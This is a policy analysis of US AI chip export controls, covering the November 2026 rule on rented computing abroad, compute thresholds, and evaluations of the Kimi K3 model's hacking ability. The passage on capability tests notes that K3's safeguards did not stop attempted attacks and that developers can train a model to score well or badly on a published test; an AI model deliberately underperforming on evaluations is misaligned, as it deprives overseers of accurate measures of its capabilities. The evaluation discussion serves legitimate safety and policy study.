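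Since 2023 BIS had required a licence to send such chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in June 2026 that this still applied. The Malaysian company in the example has no Chinese parent, so the requirement did not cover its purchase. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to BIS's first opinion on cloud computing, from January 2009.

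The gap became a political problem because of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. Diverting the chips was already illegal, but renting them out was not.

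### How the licence works

BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, the US measure of chip speed. BIS will judge applications case by case.

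Under the BIS regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. The rule also covers indirect access, which could include a Chinese company renting chips through a middleman in Singapore.

An operator might buy chips to serve Malaysian banks and take on a Chinese AI laboratory as a customer a year later. It would then need a licence to go above the limit, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. The licence requirement also applies to chips built into a foreign server, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content does not apply, as Morrison Foerster notes.

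The limit covers a single data centre or a group of "linked" ones, whose networks let them share work and copy data as a single unit. According to Morrison Foerster, it seems to count all of a site's customers from the embargoed countries together. If so, ten Chinese start-ups that each rented 100 H100s at a site would exceed it, although none of them could train a frontier model with its share.

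The licence is for moving a chip or changing its use, and the rental matters only as the purpose of that move or change. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without fully reversing it. As a result, the control appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. If a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Oregon, the rental causes no export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The remote access bill that the House passed in January would let BIS regulate the access itself, but it still needs the Senate's approval.

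### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

Newer equipment reaches the limit with fewer chips. Nvidia's GB200 system puts 72 chips in one rack, with a combined TPP of about 2.9 million, so a fifth rack would exceed the limit.

Suppose the 758 H100s run without interruption and achieve 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take

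10^26 ÷ (758 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or about ten and a half years. Training in 8-bit arithmetic might halve that. The same assumptions give these times for smaller jobs:

| Job | Computing, FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training run at the 2023 reporting threshold | 10^26 | 10.6 years |
| Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| Training DeepSeek's V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
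| Fine-tuning that takes 1 percent of a 10^26 run | 10^24 | 39 days |

A company that rents up to the limit therefore cannot keep pace with the leading developers, but it could train another V3 or adapt a large published model.

The limit is much less of an obstacle to running a finished model. A model of V3's size needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. Even at 10 percent of their peak speed, the chips would produce a million tokens per second, enough to give a hacking group more than four million answers of 20,000 tokens each day.

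Running a model is also easier to divide among several sites than training one. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at every site. Connecting all 14,000 chips for one training run would probably turn the sites into linked data centres, but each site could serve its own users without connecting to the others.

TPP also measures the chips' speed, regardless of how long a customer uses them. Renting 10,000 H100s for a week exceeds the limit thirteen times over, but renting 758 for a year stays within it and provides about four times as much computing. The limit therefore mostly prevents customers from doing large jobs quickly. That makes sense if officials care about who reaches a new capability first, since a model that takes ten years to train will be obsolete before it is finished.

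### Why the 2023 limit was 133 times higher

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required American companies to report any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. At 16-bit precision, that is equivalent to

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s,

or 1.6 billion TPP. Such a cluster could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

The two limits seem reversed at first, because the much lower one triggers the heavier duty, a requirement to get a licence, which can be refused.

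Most of the difference comes from how officials saw the companies involved. In 2023 they wanted American developers to succeed and only needed to know what the largest ones were doing. They would have learned little from a report on a cluster of 760 chips, and they would have received a great many such reports. In 2026 officials saw a Chinese developer's progress as part of the danger. If BIS wrongly stops a harmless Chinese project, the losses fall mainly on the Chinese company and the foreign firm that rents it the chips, and US officials give those losses little weight.

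The limit also has to account for evasion. The government could question an American company under oath, so a limit close to the cluster size that worried officials was good enough. A Chinese customer, however, can spread its rentals over several countries and hide behind intermediaries. If BIS had set the limit at 100,000 H100s, a customer could have rented 90,000 in Malaysia and trained a frontier model within the rules.

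The limits also differ in scope. The limit for the reporting duty applied to a whole cluster, whereas the new limit applies only to the part that serves certain customers. A data centre with 50,000 H100s therefore falls outside the new control if its Chinese customers use only 700 of them.

These reasons justify a low limit but don't explain why it should be 12 million TPP rather than 5 million or 50 million. The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let small buyers in most countries import each year without a licence. According to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, that exception was for amounts that posed no significant security risk, though BIS still excluded Chinese companies from it.

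### What officials now fear

The dangers BIS named in the November rule include weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". The rule's examples omit China's tracking of its own citizens, which BIS had named in 2022.

The exemption for recommender systems is slightly at odds with that list, because these systems select which posts people see on social media and so can help disinformation spread. BIS seems to have been thinking of models that write disinformation.

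The exemption will also be hard to enforce, because it depends on what a chip is being used for. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops language models. It could rent 50,000 chips to recommend videos without a licence under the new control. If it then trained a language model on them at night, the data centre would need a licence, but its operator might not notice the change.

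BIS also tried to stop Chinese companies from replacing American chips with their own designs, made in foreign factories, as Huawei had done with TSMC. Factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. The new rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence.

### Licences for five countries

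BIS also began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. This applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), these reports are due monthly. The exempt companies still need a licence if they rent too much computing power to Chinese customers.

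These invented cases show how the two requirements combine, leaving aside other controls such as the Entity List:

| Data centre receiving the chips | Customers | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | Local banks | Yes, because of the country |
| American company, in Malaysia | Local banks | No, if the exporter files reports |
| American company, in Malaysia | Chinese AI laboratory using 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
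| Japanese company, in Japan | Chinese carmaker using 500 H100s | No |
| Japanese company, in Japan | Chinese AI laboratory using 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese company, in Japan | Chinese online shop using 1,000 H100s for recommendations | No |

The Malaysian company needs permission to serve local banks, but its American competitor next door does not. The exemption has a security purpose, because BIS can more easily question and punish an American company. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets.

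Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for giving no country-by-country evidence of diversion and asks how much of the problem BIS could have solved by enforcing its existing rules better. Some of the evidence may be secret. The Megaspeed case offers a plausible reason for choosing Singapore and Malaysia, but it doesn't explain the choice of Brazil. Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

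The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and a lower status under the export rules for governments that tolerate evasion. Such a government would have reason to inspect its data centres more closely, though it might also look for a supplier that makes fewer demands.

### The end of the control on model weights

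The November rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control-list entry for the weights of closed models. BIS had never enforced that entry, so removing it changed nothing in practice for companies.

When BIS created the entry in January 2025, no known model had passed its threshold of 10^26 operations, but Epoch AI expected about 30 to have done so by the start of 2027. BIS therefore removed the entry just as it would have begun to cover a substantial number of models.

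Washington can still restrict a model in other ways. In June 2026 Commerce controlled Anthropic's Fable and Mythos by letter, without using the entry for weights. But a letter doesn't let every developer know in advance which models need a licence, as a public entry does. Now that the entry is gone, the standing rules cover 1,000 rented chips in Malaysia in detail but have no specific provision for an American company that wants to store its best closed model there.

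### Finding out who the customer is

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as an "important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale" to China. That is true of Nvidia's newest chips but not of the H200, for which BIS has considered Chinese orders case by case since January. A Chinese company can now ask to buy H200s in China or to rent them abroad through a data centre that applies for a licence, and Washington can approve or refuse either request.

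Much of the work falls on data centres, chip factories and exporters, which BIS requires to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. A large cloud company can check a customer's corporate records and see how many chips it uses, but will find it harder to discover that a Singapore start-up is letting someone in Shenzhen use its capacity.

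Companies will want advice on such cases but may not get much. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), which the Washington think tank CSIS published a week before the rule, describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. BIS may also find this rule awkward to interpret. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

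The unusual authorship followed a dispute over Megaspeed. ABC News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting too late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. If Trump's suggestion is right, officials held back a control they already had in order to avoid a conflict with China, and they could do the same with a broader one.

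Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million TPP limit and the counting of linked data centres to be important issues for industry. It also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals "contestable". Operators that relied on the old opinions have good reason to object if BIS now treats those rentals as violations.

BIS issued the rule without prior public comment, relying on the 2018 export control law (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. They will therefore have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the limit.

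## Does a control built for one threat work against another?

BIS justified its November 2026 rule on rented chips with dangers that range from weapons of mass destruction to disinformation, and one limit on computing power is unlikely to suit them all. The same doubt arises whenever officials keep an old control for a new danger. A control should carry over if four conditions still hold:

- Scarcity: the feared actor cannot make, replace or do without the input that the control withholds.
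- Measurement: the number in the rule, such as chip speed or training compute, rises and falls with the danger.
- Timing: officials learn about the system before it does harm.
- Reach: the law binds somebody who can prevent the harm.

The 2015 ban on Intel chips for Tianhe-2 met most of these conditions at first. BIS knew where the machine was and had legal authority over Intel, but the scarcity lasted only until NUDT had its own coprocessor.

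Four newer systems are harder cases. One model recognises targets from a drone, and another matches faces across a city. The other two are general-purpose models: Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published, and a closed American model that people use over the internet.

| System | Parameters | Training compute, FLOP | What the user needs to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone's target-recognition model | 3 million | 3 × 10^16 | A small computer board |
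| City face recognition | 65 million | 6 × 10^19 | About ten older data-centre chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion active | Unpublished, probably 10^25 to 10^26 | One server with eight recent chips, or an account |
| Closed American model | Usually unpublished | Often above 10^26 | An account |

The figures for the drone and the city are estimates for typical systems. The next table lists which controls cover each system, meaning that some licence or duty applies.

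| Control | Drone model | City face recognition | Kimi K3 | Closed American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip limits, October 2023 | No | No | Chips its developer buys | No |
| US rule on rented chips, November 2026 | No | No | Chips its developer rents | No |
| US buyer lists and end-use controls | If the seller knows the buyer or use | Listed police forces | Only its developer's purchases | Disputed |
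| US proposal on face recognition, July 2024 (not adopted) | No | Yes | No | No |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk, 2025 | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| California's SB 53, 2026 | No | No | Probably not | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 (withdrawn) | No | No | No | Two models |

No control in the table covers all four systems. The drone model is covered least, because the only controls that might apply to it depend on what a seller knows.

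### A target-recognition model on a drone

Gupta and Reddie make the main case that limits on computing power miss small weapons systems. They write that the Ukrainian military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. The models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer board that is small enough for a drone and has roughly a fourteenth of the power of an H200. Typically a pilot picks the target on a screen, and the model keeps the drone on course for the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link.

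Such models take very little computing to train. YOLOv8n, a free program that finds objects in pictures, has 3.2 million parameters and needs about 8.7 billion operations per picture. The usual rule of six operations per parameter doesn't work here, because the network uses each parameter many times as its filters slide across the picture. But training still takes about three times as many operations as use, so 100 passes through 10,000 labelled pictures need

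3 × 8.7 × 10^9 × 100 × 10,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP.

A gaming graphics card that performs 10^13 operations per second finishes the job in about 45 minutes. The threshold in SB 53 is almost four billion times the number of operations the job takes.

The board is also below the American chip limits. Nvidia rates the fastest Jetson Orin at 275 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Half of that comes from sparsity, which exporters must ignore, so the TPP is

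137.5 × 8 = 1,100.

The 2023 US export limits start at a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,600 for data-centre chips and 4,800 for others. A Jetson computer that Nvidia sold for $249 in 2024 has a TPP of about 270, well below both limits, and can run the object-detection model YOLOv8n on live video using less than 1 percent of its peak speed.

Gupta and Reddie think that small models like these would matter more than large language models in a war between great powers, because a drone that costs thousands of dollars can destroy equipment that costs millions. An enemy could do this without matching American computing power. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* partly supports this view. It describes the US military's AI as mostly narrow tools for intelligence, targeting and logistics, which have greatly increased the speed and scale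 of American air strikes in Iran. But it also finds that drones still need a lot of involvement from their pilots, so a cheap board cannot yet replace a trained operator.

BIS controls the aircraft separately, and it relaxed those controls in August 2026. National security controls now start at three hours of flying time instead of 30 minutes, and BIS has dropped a criterion based on how well a drone copes with gusts of wind (DLA Piper, 2026). According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*, the old controls had become ineffective because drones with that performance were readily available. That is a good reason to drop a control that relies on scarcity. Flying time was also a poor measure of this danger, since a drone that hits its target after 20 minutes is below both limits. BIS kept its controls on military uses and users (Cassidy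 Levy Kent, *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones*, 2026), and those apply however long the drone can fly.

### Military training data as the scarce input

If the aircraft, the board and the program are all easy to get, labelled pictures may be the only input left to control. Gupta and Reddie's example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin meant for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The labels contain military knowledge, because someone had to decide which parts of a ship were worth finding. The dataset doesn't prove that the Chinese navy has such a model, or that one would work in fog or under fire.

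RAND, an American research organisation, also looked at training data in a February 2026 report on AI and uncrewed aircraft. It advised officials to focus on specialised military data rather than on hardware that is available everywhere, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026). A summary that ChatGPT wrote and Pascal published in *RAND’s message is bracing* adds that RAND called controls on data speculative. Officials would first have to define military training data, find ways to recognise it, and distinguish models trained on it from other models.

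Licence requirements suit some data better than others. Recordings of drones that dodge fire or fly without satellite navigation are hard to get outside a war, and few civilian businesses need them. Pictures of destroyers are easy to find because journalists and tourists photograph the ships in port. A person who labels one picture a minute can finish 10,000 in about 170 hours, so requiring a licence for the labelled set might delay a foreign navy by a month.

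SIPRI also warns that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. Many states have catch-all controls on unlisted software and technology for military use, but SIPRI describes these as applying to countries under a United Nations arms embargo. It suggests extending them to other high-risk destinations and users. That would cover a company that knew it was labelling ships for a foreign navy, but not a navy that did the labelling itself.

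### Face recognition across a city

BIS named China's tracking of its own citizens among its reasons for the October 2022 chip limits, but training a face-recognition system takes too little computing for the limits to matter much. A common type of face-recognition network has about 65 million parameters and takes roughly 24 billion operations to turn one face into a list of numbers. WebFace42M, a dataset for researchers, contains 42 million pictures. Twenty passes through it take

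3 × 2.4 × 10^10 × 20 × 4.2 × 10^7 ≈ 6 × 10^19 FLOP.

A single Nvidia V100, which is too slow to fall under the 2023 limits, could do this in about two weeks at 40 percent of its peak speed.

Running the system takes more chips, but not many. Suppose 10,000 cameras each send one face per second, and the system compares every face with a database of 25 million people. Describing the faces takes 2.4 × 10^14 operations per second, and the comparisons take about 2.6 × 10^14. Ten V100s can handle both, although finding the faces in the video would take some more chips.

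A list of barred buyers can be adapted from supercomputers to surveillance much better than a chip limit can. A police force is easy to identify and can hardly hide its cameras, so officials can learn about the system in time to tell American companies not to supply it. The list still fails because the equipment is not scarce. Chinese companies sell everything the police need, and American law does not bind those companies in their home market.

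### Commercial models in military targeting

A closed American model is the easiest of the four systems for American law to reach. The developer can see what its customers ask for and can cut them off, and both California and the EU already impose duties on it. But those duties are limited to particular harms. California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. A developer could comply with both laws while an army used its model to help choose targets.

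*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that policymakers have neglected the use of commercial AI models in military intelligence and targeting. It says the debate has focused on hypothetical help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which has led to compute thresholds and proposals to restrict model weights. Meanwhile, companies have been offering commercial models for military work. The contractor Primer, for example, advertised a system that automatically writes targeting reports from public sources. There was also a proposal to use images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help the Pentagon's computers recognise battlefield conditions.

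Khlaaf, West and Whittaker also discuss Lavender and two related systems that Israel used in Gaza. They say the systems' unreliable use of personal data contributed to many civilian deaths, and they see a precedent for commercial models trained on such data, although none of the three systems is a general-purpose model.

They would therefore control data instead of computing power. They argue that civilian and military AI use much the same chips and algorithms, while the data determines what a model learns to do. They recommend removing personal information from the training data of commercial models and keeping military systems separate from those models. An American order already restricts some sales of bulk personal data to countries of concern, they note, but it does not cover models trained on that data.

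The proposal to keep personal data out of training would work best against surveillance. A model that never learned about private individuals would be less useful to someone trying to identify them from a few scraps of information. But an army usually has its own drone video, intercepted messages and lists of suspects, and can give these to a model when using it. The model then needs only a general ability to read and compare, which it can learn without personal data.

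Khlaaf, West and Whittaker also think that restrictions on weights are futile, because attackers can recover training data and copy a model's behaviour by asking it questions. That conclusion is too strong, since published attacks have recovered only fragments of training data and small parts of large models, not a complete frontier model. Distillation copies more, but it takes a great many questions, which the developer may notice.

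### Kimi K3 and controls on American suppliers

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, two weeks after Anthropic had restored access to Fable. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model 2.8 trillion parameters, divided into 896 experts, of which 16 work on each token. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time. The company has not said how much compute the training took, but its previous model offers a guide. K2 learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*. If K3 learned from the same number, its training took

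6 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 1.55 × 10^13 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

slightly less than the EU's limit of 10^25. K3 probably had more training than that, but it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. SB 53 therefore probably does not cover it, even though Moonshot's own results put it level with Fable on some tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which sets tasks that a model must do by typing commands into a computer, K3 scored 88.3 percent and Fable 88.0.

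K3 trailed leading American models at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested K3 through a hosted service and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. They used two tests on which leading American models had done well, one involving Chrome flaws and the other a simulated company network. The table also includes GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking until K3 appeared. The American models' average score on the Chrome test comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

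| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on Chrome flaws (ExploitBench) | 24 percent | 32 percent | 76 percent |
| Flaws used to run arbitrary code, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best two |

K3 could score 32 percent without taking over the browser because ExploitBench gives credit for earlier stages, such as making the program crash or reading its memory. The ranking is fairly clear, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the testers estimated K3's overall hacking skill from those 41 tasks alone, while other models had taken a wider range of tests. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

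The simulated network was also easy to attack because it had a deliberate route to the end, nobody defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The lack of defenders and penalties matters because, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American scores come from models with their safeguards switched off, so a criminal who cannot get past those safeguards might get more help from K3, the weaker model.

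The assessment gives a mixed verdict on controls that bind only American suppliers. Suppose that Commerce had kept its June order on Fable in force. For attacks that need a new way to take over a browser, the order would still have withheld something scarce, since K3 could not do this on any of the 41 flaws. For attacks on small, badly defended networks, it would have withheld very little. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

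1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent.

A full attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so 20 attempts would cost about $920. Foreign defenders, meanwhile, would have lost access to the better model.

AISI also measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. GLM-5.2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably overstated the gap slightly. It also warned that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking skill that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026.

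Anyone with a powerful enough server can now run K3 where nobody can monitor it. The model takes up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, but Moonshot lists a Dell server with eight Nvidia B300 chips as suitable. The November rule allows a foreign data centre to rent more than 20 times that server's computing power to Chinese companies without a licence.

### What a delay is worth

Defenders of chip controls can accept nearly everything Gupta and Reddie say about drones. A control on data-centre chips can be useful without stopping every weapon. If it slows the most capable AI systems, it reduces one serious danger, and governments can deal with cheap drones in other ways.

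Moonshot's experience is good evidence that chips are still scarce for this purpose. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes the company's president, Yutong Zhang: "we didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute". *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that by late July the company was looking for more Blackwell chips for a much larger model, K4. In November it gave up a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, within days of the new BIS rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, $150 million would have paid for about 4,300 chips for a year, roughly 14 times the limit in the rule.

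The chip controls may thus have some effect on criminals, a threat BIS did not design them for. BIS was mainly worried about the Chinese state when it restricted chips in 2022. But criminals anywhere can download Moonshot's models, so a shortage of chips in Beijing can also delay the models those criminals get. The June 2026 order on Anthropic could not delay Moonshot's models, because it applied to a different supplier.

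Enforcement of the chip limits is a weak point. In July, a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia GB300 chips for K3 and had distilled American models (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official was right, the limits covered the chips and Moonshot got them anyway. The shortage has also pushed Moonshot to use its chips better. The company says K3's design makes about 2.5 times better use of scale than K2's, which would have the same effect as 2.5 times as many chips.

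How much a delay helps also depends on the threat. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, RAND, 2026) concludes that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently, and that in the long run governments will have to control the things that let people use models to cause harm. For hacking, the extra months help mainly if companies use them to repair old software and monitor their networks. Delaying a military rival may be valuable in itself, but only where its forces depend on the largest models.

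It also matters where officials intervene. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, an early comparison of the options, favoured controls on the equipment for making chips over controls on AI software or data. Few companies make that equipment, so the argument from scarcity is stronger for it than for any model. The argument still does not apply to the drone, because Chinese factories can already make chips good enough for a model with 3 million parameters.

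### Limits set by what a system can do

Gupta and Reddie want to base limits on tests of what AI systems can do, partly to stop the drift in objectives they see in chip policy. CAISI would design the tests. The National AI Research Resource, a government programme that gives researchers computing power, would run them on machines cut off from the internet, so that companies could submit private models without risking a leak.

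Academics and other trusted outsiders would try to build the most capable AI systems they could from the available chips, data and algorithms. A chip maker that wanted an export licence for a new product would have to let these testers use it, and the owner of a large private dataset for generative AI would have to give them a representative sample. The Commerce Department would learn from the tests what a competent adversary might achieve, even if no company had yet built a system that capable.

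Each test would specify the data, the scoring, the conditions and the hardware. To test target recognition, for example, officials might measure how many objects a model finds in overhead pictures and how many of its finds are wrong when the images are poor or an enemy is jamming the sensors. Gupta and Reddie criticise an existing test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because it mostly checks whether a model knows dangerous facts, and they want to know whether it can carry out a dangerous task.

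If the testers got a dangerous result from a group of mid-range chips, Commerce would have to update its limits at once. Such testing measures danger better than a fixed amount of compute does, and it partly answers Hooker's complaint that governments never explained their numbers. It also allows for harmless systems, since a model that monitors crops would not count as a weapon if it needed substantial retraining to find military targets.

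But a better measure would not make the chips scarce. Testers would quickly confirm that a Jetson board can run a target-recognition model. To restrict even the fastest Jetson Orin, Commerce would have to lower its limit for ordinary chips from a TPP of 4,800 to 1,100. Nvidia's RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card, has a TPP of about 1,900, so the new limit would cover a large share of the world's gaming computers. Commerce would have great difficulty enforcing it, and foreign armies would still have the boards they had already bought. For the drone, the test would help people who design defences more than those who write export rules.

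The assessment of K3 was close to a trial of the proposal, since CAISI helped to run it and measured what the model could do. K3 completed an attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts but did not run arbitrary code through a Chrome flaw, so whether it met the trigger would depend on which test officials chose. They would have to choose before they saw the results, or a developer could reasonably suspect that they had picked the test with that company in mind.

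Whatever the trigger, the United States could not have ordered Moonshot to keep the weights private. It could have restricted Moonshot's access to chips more tightly, which might have slowed K4 but would have left K3 available. Testing would be more useful for closed American models, because their developers are under US jurisdiction and can hold a model back or strengthen its safeguards before release. The executive order of June 2026 already uses a classified test of hacking skill to select models for review, though participation is voluntary.

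The proposed definition of weaponisation could be too broad. It includes any system with the immediate capability to cause digital harm, and Gupta and Reddie give the discovery of unknown software flaws as an example. Several leading models can find such flaws, and defenders use them to do so. Commerce would need a further rule to separate tools for repairing software from weapons. That rule would probably depend on who the users are and what safeguards apply to them, and a test of the model alone measures neither.

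Gupta and Reddie recognise that companies might try to influence the tests. They would keep the testers independent of the companies, publish the methods and overall results with only narrow exceptions for security, and give independent researchers and civil society a role. But developers can train a model to do well or badly on a published test, while nobody outside government can challenge a secret one. Changing the tests often would help prevent developers from training for them, but it would also make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

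Tests of finished systems give no early warning, but Gupta and Reddie would keep compute thresholds as a secondary tool that officials update with the test results. This combination is sensible for large general-purpose models, because officials who learn of a planned training run can prepare a test. They would get no such warning about a drone model trained in 45 minutes.

For open models from abroad, much still depends on the developer. In October Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company still planned to publish the weights. It is unclear whether the joint assessment influenced Moonshot, or how easily someone with the weights could train the ability back in.
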